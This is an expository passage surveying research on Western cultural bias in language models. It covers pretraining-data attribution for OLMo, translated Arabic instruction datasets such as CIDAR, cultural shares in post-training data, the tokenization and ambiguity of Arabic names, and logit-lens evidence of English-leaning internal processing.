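Comparing whole corpora can't show which documents led a model to a particular answer. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, tried to identify these documents for OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. They gave the model English sentences to complete, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat …". For each of 110 nationalities and other cultures, they collected 300 completions about food and 300 about clothing, and extracted every dish and garment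 mentioned.

They then searched the training data for documents that could have taught the model to link, say, the kimono with Japan. A document had to mention both, and it had to be mainly about Japan. To check this, they compared how often it named Japan with how often it named other cultures:

S = log₂(mentions of Japan / mentions of all other cultures)

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A document that names Japan eight times and other cultures three times scores about 1.4. Documents that scored 0 or more counted if "kimono" and "Japan" were close enough together for the model to process them at once. Those that scored between −1 and 0 counted only if the two words were within two sentences of each other.

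Next, the researchers calculated what share of the documents that mention kimonos met these conditions for Japan, and did the same for every other culture for which the model had written "kimono". If Japan's share was far higher than the others, they called the kimono a memorized item for Japan. They called an item generic if the model wrote it for at least half of the 110 cultures.

| | Food | Clothing |
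|---|---|---|
| Memorized items, as a share of distinct items | 46% | 26% |
| Memorized items, as a share of answers | 4% | 1% |
| Generic items, as a share of distinct items | 4% | 11% |
| Generic items, as a share of answers | 79% | 91% |

OLMo could produce over a thousand dishes with a strong link to some culture, but it mostly wrote chicken, rice and meat. For clothing, it wrote jeans, shirts and sweaters. Memorized dishes made up 42 percent of the answers for Mexico and none for Trinidad.

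OLMo produces the generic words so often largely because they are common. Almost all the generic clothing words appeared at least 1,000 times as often in the training data as the memorized ones. This could also explain some answers that look Western. A list like CAMeL's might count jeans as Western, but OLMo may have written the word for so many cultures because it is common in English text, rather than because the model favors Western culture.

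The model also memorized more dishes and garments from cultures with more documents in the training data (rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.54, respectively). It tended to attribute items from well-covered cultures to less-covered ones. For example, it associated kimonos with South Koreans, and the training data contained documents on Asian fashion that mentioned both South Korea and Japan.

Part of the link between coverage and memorization may come from how memorization is defined. A culture with few documents has few chances to meet the conditions, whatever the model has learned. Li and colleagues checked the method by asking people from eight countries which items were typical of their own culture. The answers agreed well with the memorized garments (an F1 score of 0.85) and less well with the dishes (0.67). In some of the disagreements, the method linked a country with clothes that people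 wear there even if they don't consider them typical, such as business suits in Japan and Western-style wedding dresses in India.

The study has limits as an explanation of Western answers in Arabic or Hindi. Its prompts were in English and always named a culture, so it did not test what OLMo assumes by default. Like the corpus comparison, it relies on correlations, because the researchers did not remove documents and retrain the model. They found similar results on a later version of OLMo, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis on GPT or Gemini, whose training data is not public.

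## Translated instructions and the data used after pretraining

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but it teaches a model what a good answer looks like. For languages other than English, developers often translate this text from English. A model can therefore learn to answer in correct Arabic from examples that describe American life.

### What the data looks like

An item of instruction data is a request paired with a good response. Training works much as it does in pretraining, except that only the response counts. If x is the request and y the response, the training program adjusts the model to reduce

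L = −log P(y | x)

This makes the response more probable after that request.

Preference data pairs a request with two responses, one of which a person or another model preferred. One common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization, which Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, compare with two other methods. It reduces

L = −log σ(β(r₊ − r₋))

Here r₊ is the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred response's current probability to its probability before this stage, and r₋ is the same for the rejected response. The constant β limits how far the model moves from its starting point, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two responses matters, so if someone asks in Arabic for a dinner menu and both responses include roast turkey, the comparison does not train the model to leave it out.

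Reasoning data adds worked steps before the final answer. Most of it covers subjects where a program can check the result. About 89 percent of the items in OpenThoughts, a public collection, are mathematics.

### How a translated instruction stays American

Developers translate instructions because writing new examples is expensive. *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts translation with the Aya Dataset, for which volunteers around the world spent a year writing and editing examples in their own languages. Translation is still in use. *Beyond Bilingual Transfer* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to write about 200,000 instructions from English texts and then translate them into Japanese, Korean and Chinese.

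An English dataset might contain the request "Write a short message inviting a neighbor to dinner" with the response "Hi John, join us for Thanksgiving on Thursday at five. Feel free to bring a bottle of wine. Emily." The table shows what happens to this invented example in a good Arabic translation.

| English | Arabic | What stays American |
|---|---|---|
| Write | *uktub*, a command in the form used to a man | Nothing |
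| Hi John | *marhaban Jun* | The name, now in Arabic letters |
| Thanksgiving | *Eid al-Shukr*, literally "feast of thanks" | The holiday |
| Thursday at five | The usual Arabic words for the day and hour | The day of the holiday and an early dinner |
| Bring a bottle of wine | The verb takes the masculine form because John is a man | The assumption that host and guest drink |

An Arabic teacher would find no mistake in this item. But the request didn't mention the United States, so training on the item makes an American reply more probable after a neutral Arabic request, which is a Western default. If the request had asked for a Thanksgiving invitation, the same reply would have taught the model something accurate about an American holiday. The harm therefore depends on which request the reply is paired with, and counting Western names in a dataset won't reveal it.

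Some developers translate only the request and have a model write a new response in the target language. This avoids stilted translations, but the response reflects the defaults of the model that writes it. GPT-3.5, a popular choice, had one of the highest scores for Western bias in the original CAMeL tests.

### Arabic instruction sets

Many Arabic instruction datasets derive from Alpaca, a collection of English instructions and responses that Stanford researchers generated with a language model. *CIDAR* (Alyafeai, Almubarak and colleagues, 2024) lists the main ones, and the table shows four of them alongside the paper's own dataset.

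| Dataset | Arabic items | How the developers made it |
|---|---|---|
| Jais instructions | 3,683,144 | Mostly translations of English sets, plus two new sets about the United Arab Emirates and the region |
| AceGPT instructions | 363,155 | Translated questions and questions from Arabic Quora, with responses by GPT-4 |
| Bactrian-X | 67,017 | Instructions from Google Translate, with responses by GPT-3.5 |
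| Alpaca Arabic Instruct | 52,002 | Alpaca put through Google Translate, with no corrections |
| CIDAR | 10,000 | Mostly translated Alpaca items that Arabic speakers then edited |

Text that Arabic speakers wrote themselves is scarce. OpenAssistant, another volunteer project, collected 161,400 messages in 35 languages, and only 666 of its items are in Arabic. Alkhowaiter, Alshahrani and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, reviewed 366 public Arabic post-training datasets and classed under 1 percent as being for cultural alignment. They classed datasets by purpose, so a set of questions about Arab history could count as question answering instead. They also found another 341 datasets that they left uncategorized.

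CIDAR was an attempt to correct the translated data by hand. Its developers took 9,109 items from a filtered version of Alpaca, translated them with GPT-3.5, and added 891 questions and answers about Arabic from a language-advice website. About 12 reviewers then went through the items, fixing the language and replacing Western content, for example by changing the name John Smith to Ali Khalid. Changing one word in a request about tourist sights in an American state could mean rewriting the whole response.

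The reviewers changed 64.5 percent of the translated items. This figure covers both bad Arabic and foreign content, so it doesn't show how many items were culturally out of place. Editing changed the most common places from the United States and New York to Yemen and Egypt, and the most common name from John to Muhammad. Before editing, most Arab countries appeared only about ten times each. Sudan appeared far more often, but only because the Arabic for peanut means "Sudanese bean" and the data contained many recipes.

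To see whether the editing mattered, Alyafeai and colleagues trained one copy of AceGPT on the unedited translations and another on CIDAR. Asked in Arabic for something to cover the head, the first suggested straw hats and woolly hats, and the second suggested a *shemagh*, the patterned headscarf common in the Gulf. For a perfume brand, the first suggested "Scentiments" and the second *Al-Aseel* ("the authentic"). For a script to use on a wall, the first suggested Myriad Pro, noting that it works on Windows, and the second suggested Thuluth, a classical style of Arabic calligraphy.

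These examples are a few chosen requests with one answer each, and Alyafeai and colleagues report no overall score. The CIDAR copy's answers also had faults. It recommended a shemagh decorated with verses from the Quran, although shemaghs normally have a woven check pattern. Asked how to renew an identity card, it described a visit to a Saudi office, which would not help a Moroccan. The reviewers had tended to write about the countries they came from or lived in, and they avoided religion because they considered it too sensitive.

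### Bad translation or missing local knowledge

A translated dataset can be clumsily worded, and it can lack local content. Chen and colleagues tried to separate these two faults with round-trip translation. They took examples that Russian and Chinese speakers had written for Aya and translated them into English and back. The result has been translated twice, so it should read worse than text translated once from English, but it keeps its Russian or Chinese subject matter.

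Five models were trained on each kind of data, using two translation systems, and tested on exams written in Chinese. Models trained on the round-trip data scored higher in all ten comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.8 percentage points. In Russian, they scored higher in only six of ten. Missing local content therefore seems to matter more than clumsy language in Chinese. The Russian result is close to what chance would produce, and the Russian training set had only 423 examples.

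The superficial alignment hypothesis gives a reason to expect small effects. It holds that a strong model learns mainly the format of a good answer from instruction data and gets its knowledge from pretraining. Consistent with this, the advantage of native data on the Chinese exams almost disappeared when Chen and colleagues used a much lower learning rate, so that each training step changed the model less. On open-ended questions, however, native data kept a large lead in some tests, even when they mixed several languages in training. All these tests measure the quality of answers, so they provide little evidence about defaults.

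### How much post-training data is cultural

*The Culture Funnel* measures how much of the data is about culture at all. Researchers at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, used a language model to label 5.6 million items from ten datasets. An item counted as cultural if it involved, for example, local customs, social norms, values or stereotypes. The table shows seven of the datasets.

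| Dataset | Use | Items labeled | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instructions | 1,510,000 | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preferences | 61,900 | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | Instructions by volunteers | 134,000 | 68% |
| PRISM | Preferences from people in many countries | 8,010 | 50% |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with chatbots | 2,910,000 | 24% |

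The overall cultural share rises from 12 percent in the instruction data (Dolci) to 18 percent in the preference data (UltraFeedback), although the researchers describe a consistent decline through the stages of training. The share rises because mathematics makes up 42 percent of Dolci but only 4 percent of UltraFeedback. Without mathematics, the cultural share of both sets is between 18 and 19 percent.

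The growth of mathematics explains only part of the much bigger drop after pretraining, because the cultural share also falls within the humanities and arts, from 88 percent in CulturaX to 49 percent in Dolci. If Dolci had the same mix of subjects as CulturaX but kept its own cultural share within each subject, about 26 percent of it would be cultural, which is twice the actual figure but still far below CulturaX's 65 percent.

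Part of the remaining gap may come from the method. For CulturaX, the labeling model was given whole documents, and a long web page is more likely than a short request to mention a wedding custom or a national dish. For the other sets, it was given only what the user wrote, on the assumption that a cultural request leads to a cultural response. A request to invite a neighbor to dinner would therefore count as non-cultural, even if the response included turkey and wine. The study can't detect such pairings, which are the most direct way for training data to teach a model a Western default.

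The CulturaX sample also has a much smaller proportion of English than most models' training data. It contains up to 100,000 English documents and 10,000 in each other language, so Amharic has a tenth as many as English.

Comparing Aya with Dolci is fairer, because both consist of instructions and the model read only the requests. The gap between 68 and 12 percent shows that short requests can be highly cultural when people write about their own lives. But Aya is less than a tenth the size of Dolci, so adding all of it to a large training mixture would raise the overall share only modestly.

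People disagree about what counts as cultural. In each of several languages, three native speakers labelled 100 requests, and the researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Alpha for culture ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, with 0.29 in Arabic, while alpha for location was mostly above 0.7. Because there were seven culture labels, some annotators may have agreed that a request was cultural but disagreed about the type, which wouldn't affect the total number of requests counted as cultural.

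Some of the labels are also odd, because the labeling model is instructed to treat a request to translate a book passage from Russian to Korean as cultural, whatever the book is about. By the study's figures, translation requests make up more than a quarter of the cultural requests in Dolci, UltraFeedback, OpenThoughts and ShareLM combined.

Questions about Western topics, such as Brexit or making friends with Americans, also count as "cultural". A developer could therefore raise the cultural share of an Arabic dataset by translating requests about Thanksgiving.

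The location labels are more useful for this purpose. In the Arabic part of CulturaX, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Morocco, Iraq and Syria were the five most common locations for cultural text and made up about 45 percent of the items with a location. In the Portuguese part, Brazil made up 74 percent and the United States about 1 percent. These figures leave out purely factual mentions of places, but they make it harder to blame a Western default in Portuguese on a lack of local text in pretraining.

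The researchers also tested whether adding languages to a dataset adds cultural content. They started with the English part of each dataset and added the other languages one at a time, from largest to smallest. The number of places covered kept growing, but the share of examples about culture soon stopped rising. Swahili examples may add Kenya and Tanzania to the places covered, but the cultural share stays low if most of those examples are about programming, and translated mathematics problems add neither places nor cultural content.

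### American answers before and after tuning

Mor-Lan and colleagues examined what post-training does to a model's answers, which none of these counts measures. They used LocQA, their set of questions that name no country, to compare base models with the instruction-tuned versions that the same developers released. The models had 4 to 72 billion parameters and included Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 3.

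Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers put three solved examples before each test question. The examples were questions about 2 + 2, the largest ocean and the planet closest to the Sun, which have the same answers everywhere. Both versions of each model received them in the language of the test.

In every model family, the tuned version gave American answers more often than its base. Larger models also did so more than smaller ones, both before and after tuning. But tuning tended to reduce the imbalance among countries that share a language. To measure this imbalance, the researchers took each country's representation score R, for which 1 is neutral, and averaged its distance from 1:

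D = average of |R(c) − 1|

If France scored 1.4 and Haiti 0.6, D would be 0.4. If tuning brought them to 1.1 and 0.9, it would fall to 0.1.

Tuned models gave more answers per question, perhaps because their training rewards replies that cover several possibilities. Mor-Lan and colleagues think this caused both changes. A French reply that lists emergency numbers for France, Haiti and Canada treats the three countries more equally than a reply with only the French number, but it also includes 911, which is the US number too. Across the models, the increase in the number of answers correlated at 0.95 with the increase in American bias, but at only 0.47 with the fall in imbalance. A correlation at least as strong as 0.47 would occur by chance about one time in seven (p = 0.146).

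The figure of 0.95 is less informative than it looks because the two measures partly count the same thing. For a question in Japanese, the automatic checker looked only for the Japanese and American answers, so when Japan has a single right answer, a reply can score as having two only if it includes the American one.

Because a base model and its tuned version share their pretraining, differences in pretraining text can't explain why their scores differ. Pretraining may still have supplied the American facts that tuning brings out. Post-training usually combines instruction tuning, preference tuning and other training, so comparing the two models can't show which of these raised the bias or whether translated examples contributed. Tuned models may simply have given usable answers more often, which would also raise their American score.

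English examples might have the same effect without being translated, because training in English can change how a model behaves in other languages. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) found that in six of nine languages, Zephyr, whose instruction data was 99.9 percent English, was significantly worse than its base model at finding answers in a passage.

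Another test by Ryan and colleagues makes it unlikely that listing explains everything, because a model can't list several countries' views in it. They gave base and tuned models 245 survey questions with fixed options and compared the probability of each option with the answers of people in seven countries. The base version of Llama 2 matched American opinion better than Jordanian opinion by 0.3 percentage points, and the chat version by 4.5. The base version matched American opinion 2.5 points worse than Nigerian opinion, while the chat version matched it 3.5 points better. The American match did not change significantly relative to Germany or Australia. These shifts are small, and they concern opinions, not facts, in models from 2023, but the other tuned models moved in a similar direction.

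To find which stage of training changes a model's opinions, Bhatia and colleagues trained models and tested them along the way with 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. Instruction data had a large, early effect. When they trained a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. The original English Alpaca, the source of many Arabic instruction sets, barely changed that probability but made the model more supportive of immigration.

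Preference training usually changed the model's stance less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which the preferred and rejected responses tended to express the same values, as in the example of the two turkey dinners. When they built pairs that clearly differed in values, preference training could change the model's stance. Even with ordinary data the effect was not always small, and one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. The experiments show that the choice of instructions can set a model's opinions, but they used English data, so they do not show that translated instructions make Arabic answers Western.

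A chatbot trained with a biased reward model doesn't necessarily pick up the bias either. A reward model scores responses so that another model can learn to produce high-scoring ones. Ryan and colleagues had the reward model used to train the chatbot Starling score answers to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries closely matched American opinion in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93. Yet Starling itself ranked countries much as its base model had. The researchers suggest that questions about countries rarely came up in the preference training, so the reward model had little chance to influence those answers.

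## Ambiguous Arabic words and how models split them

Many Arab towns, dishes and people have names that are also everyday Arabic words. This ambiguity can make a model handle them worse than Western names, whatever subjects its training text covers. Tarek Naous and Wei Xu examined this possibility in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, where they tried to explain why the gap in how models handle Arab and Western entities is larger in Arabic than in English.

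### The same names in Arabic and English

Naous and Xu built CAMeL-2, which lists every entity in both Arabic and English. It has 58,086 entities, nearly three times as many as the original CAMeL, and 367 contexts with a blank for an entity. The new entities came from Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap, a public map database that helped raise the number of Arab places from 1,061 to 23,765. CAMeL-2 leaves out the original's clothing category.

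The contexts consist of 250 culturally grounded prompts from the original test and 117 taken from longer tweets that mention the entity less directly. In one of these tweets, the writer decides to cook a certain dish so that a tired mother won't have to. Naous and Xu translated all the contexts into English. They then filled the gaps in the longer ones with Arab and Western entities and asked models to extract the dish, place or name. The answer is always in the passage, so this tests reading comprehension. The table shows how often the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 found the entity.

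| Type | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Football clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Men's names | 75.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| Places of worship | 82.5% | 83.0% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Authors | 92.6% | 90.3% | 99.0% | 99.2% |
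| Drinks | 82.7% | 78.2% | 99.1% | 97.7% |

In Arabic, Llama did much better on Western entities for places, women's names and football clubs, but not for the other five types. XLM-R, which Naous and Xu trained to mark names in text, did better on Western entities in all eight types, by 27 points for places. AceGPT-v2, a version of Llama 3 with further Arabic training, did about equally well on both cultures when averaged over the eight types, and it found 89 percent of Arab dishes but 79 percent of Western ones. Naous and Xu's claim that models are consistently better at recognizing Western entities in Arabic is therefore true of XLM-R but not of AceGPT-v2.

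Llama also found Western entities less often in Arabic than in English. For Western men's names, its accuracy fell from 99.8 to 76.2 percent. Few of those names mean anything else in Arabic, so much of the drop probably reflects Llama's weaker Arabic. Only the extra drop for Arab entities needs a separate explanation. Obscurity can't be the main reason. The map database includes villages and suburbs that few people outside the country have heard of, but Llama found nearly all the Arab places in English.

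Models also did better in English when they had to choose an entity for the gap. Their CBS fell for nearly every entity type, to between 15 and 30 percent for names and places. The exception was food and drink, which models struggled with in both languages. The content of the training text alone does not easily explain the general improvement, since English text is hardly less Western than Arabic text.

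### Names that are also ordinary words

Arabic forms many words by fitting a root, usually three consonants, into a pattern of vowels and extra letters. *Morphemes Without Borders* (Alakeel, Qwaider et al., 2026) gives the example of the root k-t-b, which relates to writing and becomes *maktub*, "written". The same pattern turns q-l-b into the word for "flipped". The feminine form of that word is also the name of a rice dish, Makloube, which cooks turn upside down to serve. The Arabic word for lasagne, by contrast, is a foreign word spelled by sound and has no other meaning.

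Naous and Xu illustrate the difference with a passage about a grandmother who makes the best Makloube. The model found the dish in the English version but not in the Arabic one. When they replaced Makloube with lasagne, the model found it in both. Place names have the same problem. The place name Al-Hamraa also means "red", while Beirut comes from Phoenician and has no other meaning in Arabic.

Arabic has no capital letters, and most modern texts leave out the marks for short vowels, so one written form can stand for several words (*A Survey on Arabic Named Entity Recognition*, 2023). *A Panoramic Survey of Natural Language Processing in the Arab World* (2020) had already listed the confusion of names with adjectives among the main obstacles to finding names in Arabic.

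To compare the two languages, Naous and Xu took the 100 most frequent names in a large web corpus and had software label each occurrence as a noun, verb, adjective or something else. They then calculated the entropy, which measures how mixed the labels are:

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of occurrences with label t. A word that is always a noun has an entropy of 0, and one that is a noun half the time and an adjective the other half has 1 bit. The entropy was 0.80 bits for Arabic and 0.10 for English. Removing capital letters raised the English figure to 0.27, so capitals account for a small part of the difference.

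Ambiguity also explains why accuracy fell for the most frequent Arab entities. Models usually learn a word better the more often it appears in their training data, and accuracy did rise with frequency at first. It was highest for entities that occurred roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times in the corpus and dropped above a million occurrences, much more steeply in Arabic than in English. But the counts include every use of a spelling, so a village whose name means "new" gets a huge count because Arabic speakers constantly write "new". The village itself may appear in the corpus only a few times.

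For a more direct test, Naous and Xu took the 100 most frequent place names from each Arab country and used a dictionary to check which had other meanings. Most of the largest models were right nearly 90 percent of the time on names with one meaning, but barely reached 70 percent on ambiguous ones. Accuracy was highest for countries such as the Comoros, where few place names are Arabic words, and fell to between 40 and 60 percent for some countries where many are. Accuracy on Western place names written in Arabic was near 90 percent for every country.

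This is enough to produce a gap between cultures even if a model treats both alike. Let s be the share of Arab names that are ambiguous, A₁ the accuracy on names with one meaning and A₂ the accuracy on ambiguous names. If no Western name is ambiguous, the gap is

G = s × (A₁ − A₂)

If a model is 90 percent accurate on unambiguous names and 70 percent accurate on ambiguous ones, and 60 percent of Arab names but no Western names are ambiguous, its accuracy is 12 points lower on Arab names. In practice, a few Western names are ambiguous too. In Arabic script, Ben is spelled like "son of" and a word for ground coffee, and Yvonne can be spelled like iPhone.

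### Words shared with Persian and Urdu

Persian, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish are also written in Arabic script, and a multilingual model learns from all of them. The name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane, for example, looks the same as a Persian word that Naous and Xu translate as "weight". They counted how often each Arab entity's spelling occurred in these languages and in Tajik. The more often it occurred, the worse models were at finding the entity in Arabic passages, and the more often they preferred a Western entity when filling in a blank. The effect was clearest for places and food. First names were less affected, probably because many Arab first names are also used in Iran and Pakistan.

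Part of this effect may come from the Arabic ambiguity already measured. Persian and Urdu borrowed thousands of everyday words from Arabic, so a spelling that is common in Persian is often an ordinary word in Arabic too. Naous and Xu didn't separate this ambiguity from the overlap between languages. Tajik can't have contributed much, because most people now write it in Cyrillic.

Experiments that control which tokens two languages share have had mixed results. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained 24 small models from scratch, each on English and one other language. When the English–Arabic model shared only tokens whose meanings differed between the languages, it represented those tokens as more alike than tokens that did match in meaning. That is the kind of confusion Naous and Xu describe. Yet this model did better than one with no shared tokens.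 After both were trained on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it was right 49 percent of the time in Arabic, against 33 percent, about chance, for the other.

Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, studied words such as "brand", which means "fire" in Dutch. When their Dutch–English models stored such a word as one shared token, the models predicted it more easily than comparable words that exist in only one of the languages, because the shared token occurred more often in training. But sharing a token could help a model predict a word while making it harder for the model to recognize that word as a name.

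### How a tokenizer splits a name

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before a model processes it. Developers build the list of possible tokens from a sample of text. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common method, byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters, then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighboring units and adds the result to the list. It stops when the list reaches a chosen size, often tens of thousands of tokens.

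Common words therefore end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. Naous and Xu give two villages as examples. Djedida is spelled like the Arabic for "new", so its letters often occur together and merge into one token. Yoboki isn't an Arabic word, so its letters remain in several pieces. Most Arabic words need more than one token, so a word with its own token is usually very common. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) reports an average of about 2.4 tokens per word in Arabic, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 in English.

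Each token starts out as the same list of numbers wherever it appears. The list for Djedida is identical in the Arabic for "a new car" and "the road to Djedida", and it mainly reflects the meaning "new" because nearly all the word's uses in training have that meaning. The later layers have to use the surrounding words to identify the village. Yoboki's pieces also occur in other words, but they rarely follow one another in that order except in the village's name, so little ambiguity remains once the model has combined them.

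The results for Arab places fit this account. Accuracy was lowest for names stored as one token, especially when the token was also an ordinary word. Accuracy improved as the number of tokens rose, and models had much less trouble with ambiguity when a name had three or more. But the tokenizer leaves names whole because they are frequent, and very frequent names are the most likely to have other meanings. Naous and Xu didn't compare different splits of the same name, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the splitting.

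They also compared models with different numbers of Arabic tokens in their vocabularies. On names stored as one token, models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies did best, and accuracy dropped for those with very large ones. The problem was clearest in ARBERT, which has about 93,000 Arabic tokens. A larger vocabulary keeps more words whole, so fewer ambiguous names benefit from being split.

This comparison is weak evidence about vocabulary size, because the models also differ in other ways. The four generative models range from 13 to 70 billion parameters, and larger models are better at ambiguous names. Each model was also tested on different names, since a name that is one token for Jais may be three for Llama. Naous and colleagues found the opposite tendency in the Asian languages of Camellia, where models whose tokenizers covered a language's script better also chose local entities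 more often. They suggest that good coverage is a sign of more training text in that language.

*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports a more controlled test that varied the Arabic vocabulary of one small Llama model from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Larger vocabularies split words into fewer pieces but did not reliably change the model's accuracy on general Arabic tests. Those tests don't single out ambiguous names, so a drop in accuracy on them could have gone unnoticed.

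Naous and Xu call for tokenizers that can handle words with several meanings. Splitting words into their grammatical parts, as some Arabic tokenizers try to, may not be enough. Alakeel and colleagues asked seven models to form Arabic words from roots and patterns, including invented roots. GPT-4 came second, although its tokenizer splits Arabic words into more than three pieces on average, mostly in the wrong places. Fanar, whose tokenizer was designed to split Arabic words into their grammatical parts, did badly on the invented roots. No way of splitting *maqluba* can show whether the writer means the dish or the adjective, because both are spelled the same.

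### What ambiguity can and can't explain

Some of the measured bias against Arab entities therefore comes from the structure of Arabic, and balancing the content of the training text would probably not remove it. Nobody has yet trained a model on balanced text and repeated the test to check this. But even if a developer added millions of pages about Arab villages, Djedida would still be spelled like "new". ARBERT was trained only on Arabic, yet its gap between Arab and Western places was 29 points, slightly larger than XLM-R's. Naous and Xu call the Western bias "perceived" because a model can do worse on Arab names without favoring the West.

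The weakness isn't unique to Arabic, and it may shrink as models improve. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models English passages containing unusual but real names, such as Albanir, which differs by one letter from Albania. The models found a 20 to 40 percent smaller share of these names than of common ones, but newer generations generally did better. The generative models in CAMeL-2 date from 2024 or earlier, so their gaps may be larger than those in current models.

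Ambiguity may explain why a model fails to recognize Makloube as a dish in a passage, but it is a poor explanation for why a model chooses lasagne over every other dish when writing about an Arab grandmother's dinner. The probability of writing a word is the total across all its meanings, so a second meaning should, if anything, make the word more likely to appear. The Dutch–English results point the same way.

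Yet the CBS was highest for the most frequent Arab entities, which are often ambiguous. The scoring could be part of the reason, because the score partly depends on how the tokenizer splits a name. If CAMeL-2 averages the probabilities of a name's tokens, as the original CAMeL did, a Western name split into several tokens scores higher because its later tokens are easy to predict, while a one-token Arab name gets no such help. Multiplying the probabilities, as Camellia does, avoids that problem but can favor one-token names. Lesci and colleagues estimate that in a model with 850 million parameters, a word is about 2.7 times as likely when it has its own token as when it is split in two.

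Camellia also shows that the entities a model recognizes best are not always the ones it prefers. In Japanese passages, Gemma found Japanese entities 16 points more often than Western ones, yet the models tested ranked many Western entities above local ones when filling a gap. The food and drink results in CAMeL-2 are even harder to explain by ambiguity. In English, "Makloube" has only one meaning and Llama found 96 percent of Arab dishes, yet models often preferred Western food in sentences that called for an Arab dish.

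## English-leaning processing inside multilingual models

A model that recognizes an Arab dish but still favors Western food may lack information about when people would serve the dish, or it may have that information and not use it. One popular explanation for the second case is that models "think in English". On this view, a model turns a Hindi question into English internally, settles on an answer and translates it back. American assumptions could then enter at the middle step, even when the question and the answer are both in perfect Hindi. Researchers can partly check this in open models, whose published parameters let anyone record the numbers inside each layer.

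### Reading the middle layers

The usual tool is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A model normally scores the words in its vocabulary only after the last layer. But the lists of numbers in earlier layers have the same length, so researchers can put any of them through the same final step and see which word the model would have produced at that point. If h is the list after some layer and u(v) is the list that represents token v at the output, the score of v is

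s(v) = u(v) · h

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, as it does at the end of the model.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Meta's Llama 2 models, whose training text was about 90 percent English. In one task, the model received four French words with their Chinese translations and then had to translate a fifth, such as *fleur*. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, no sensible word stood out in the first 40. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word "flower" was more likely than the Chinese word, *hua*, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. The pattern was similar when the model filled gaps in Chinese, German, French and Russian sentences.

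Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model learned mostly from English. They prefer this explanation to the idea that the model translates everything into English first, partly because most of the information in the middle layers has no direct effect on the word scores, so the logit lens can't detect it.

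In an invented example of how this could work, each list has only two numbers. The first represents the concept of a flower, and the second represents the language, positive for Chinese and negative for English.

| List | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|
| The token "flower" | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| The token *hua* | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| A middle layer | 3 | 0 |
| A late layer | 3 | 2 |

At the middle layer, "flower" scores 3.0 and *hua* scores 1.8, which makes "flower" about 3.3 times as likely. "Flower" scores higher because the English token contains more of the concept, not because the model has selected English, since the language value at that layer is 0. At the late layer, "flower" scores 2.0 and *hua* scores 3.4, which makes *hua* about four times as likely.

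Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, take the stronger view that models make key decisions in a representation close to English. They had four open models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the model's layers before the model produced the word itself. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. Grammatical words such as *du* mostly did not appear in English first.

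The English equivalent appeared for 41 percent of Mandarin words in Aya 23, which was trained on 23 languages, and for 71 percent in Gemma 2, which was trained mainly on English. Some matches in the European languages mean little because the words are spelled the same in English, as "water" is in Dutch, but shared spelling can't explain the Mandarin figures.

Schut and colleagues also changed the numbers inside the models to push the output toward a topic, such as animals. Changes calculated from English sentences generally worked better than changes calculated from the language the model was writing in. This is better evidence than the logit lens alone because it shows that the English-like processing affects which words come out. The topics weren't cultural, so the experiment can't show whether changes calculated from English also make the content more American.

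Researchers still disagree about how to describe this English-leaning processing. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) questions the widespread assumption that models think in English, noting that some now do better in other languages on certain tasks. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the internal predictions of reasoning models develop in much the same way in every language and broadly match the English pattern. Both findings are compatible with the idea that models' internal concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages.

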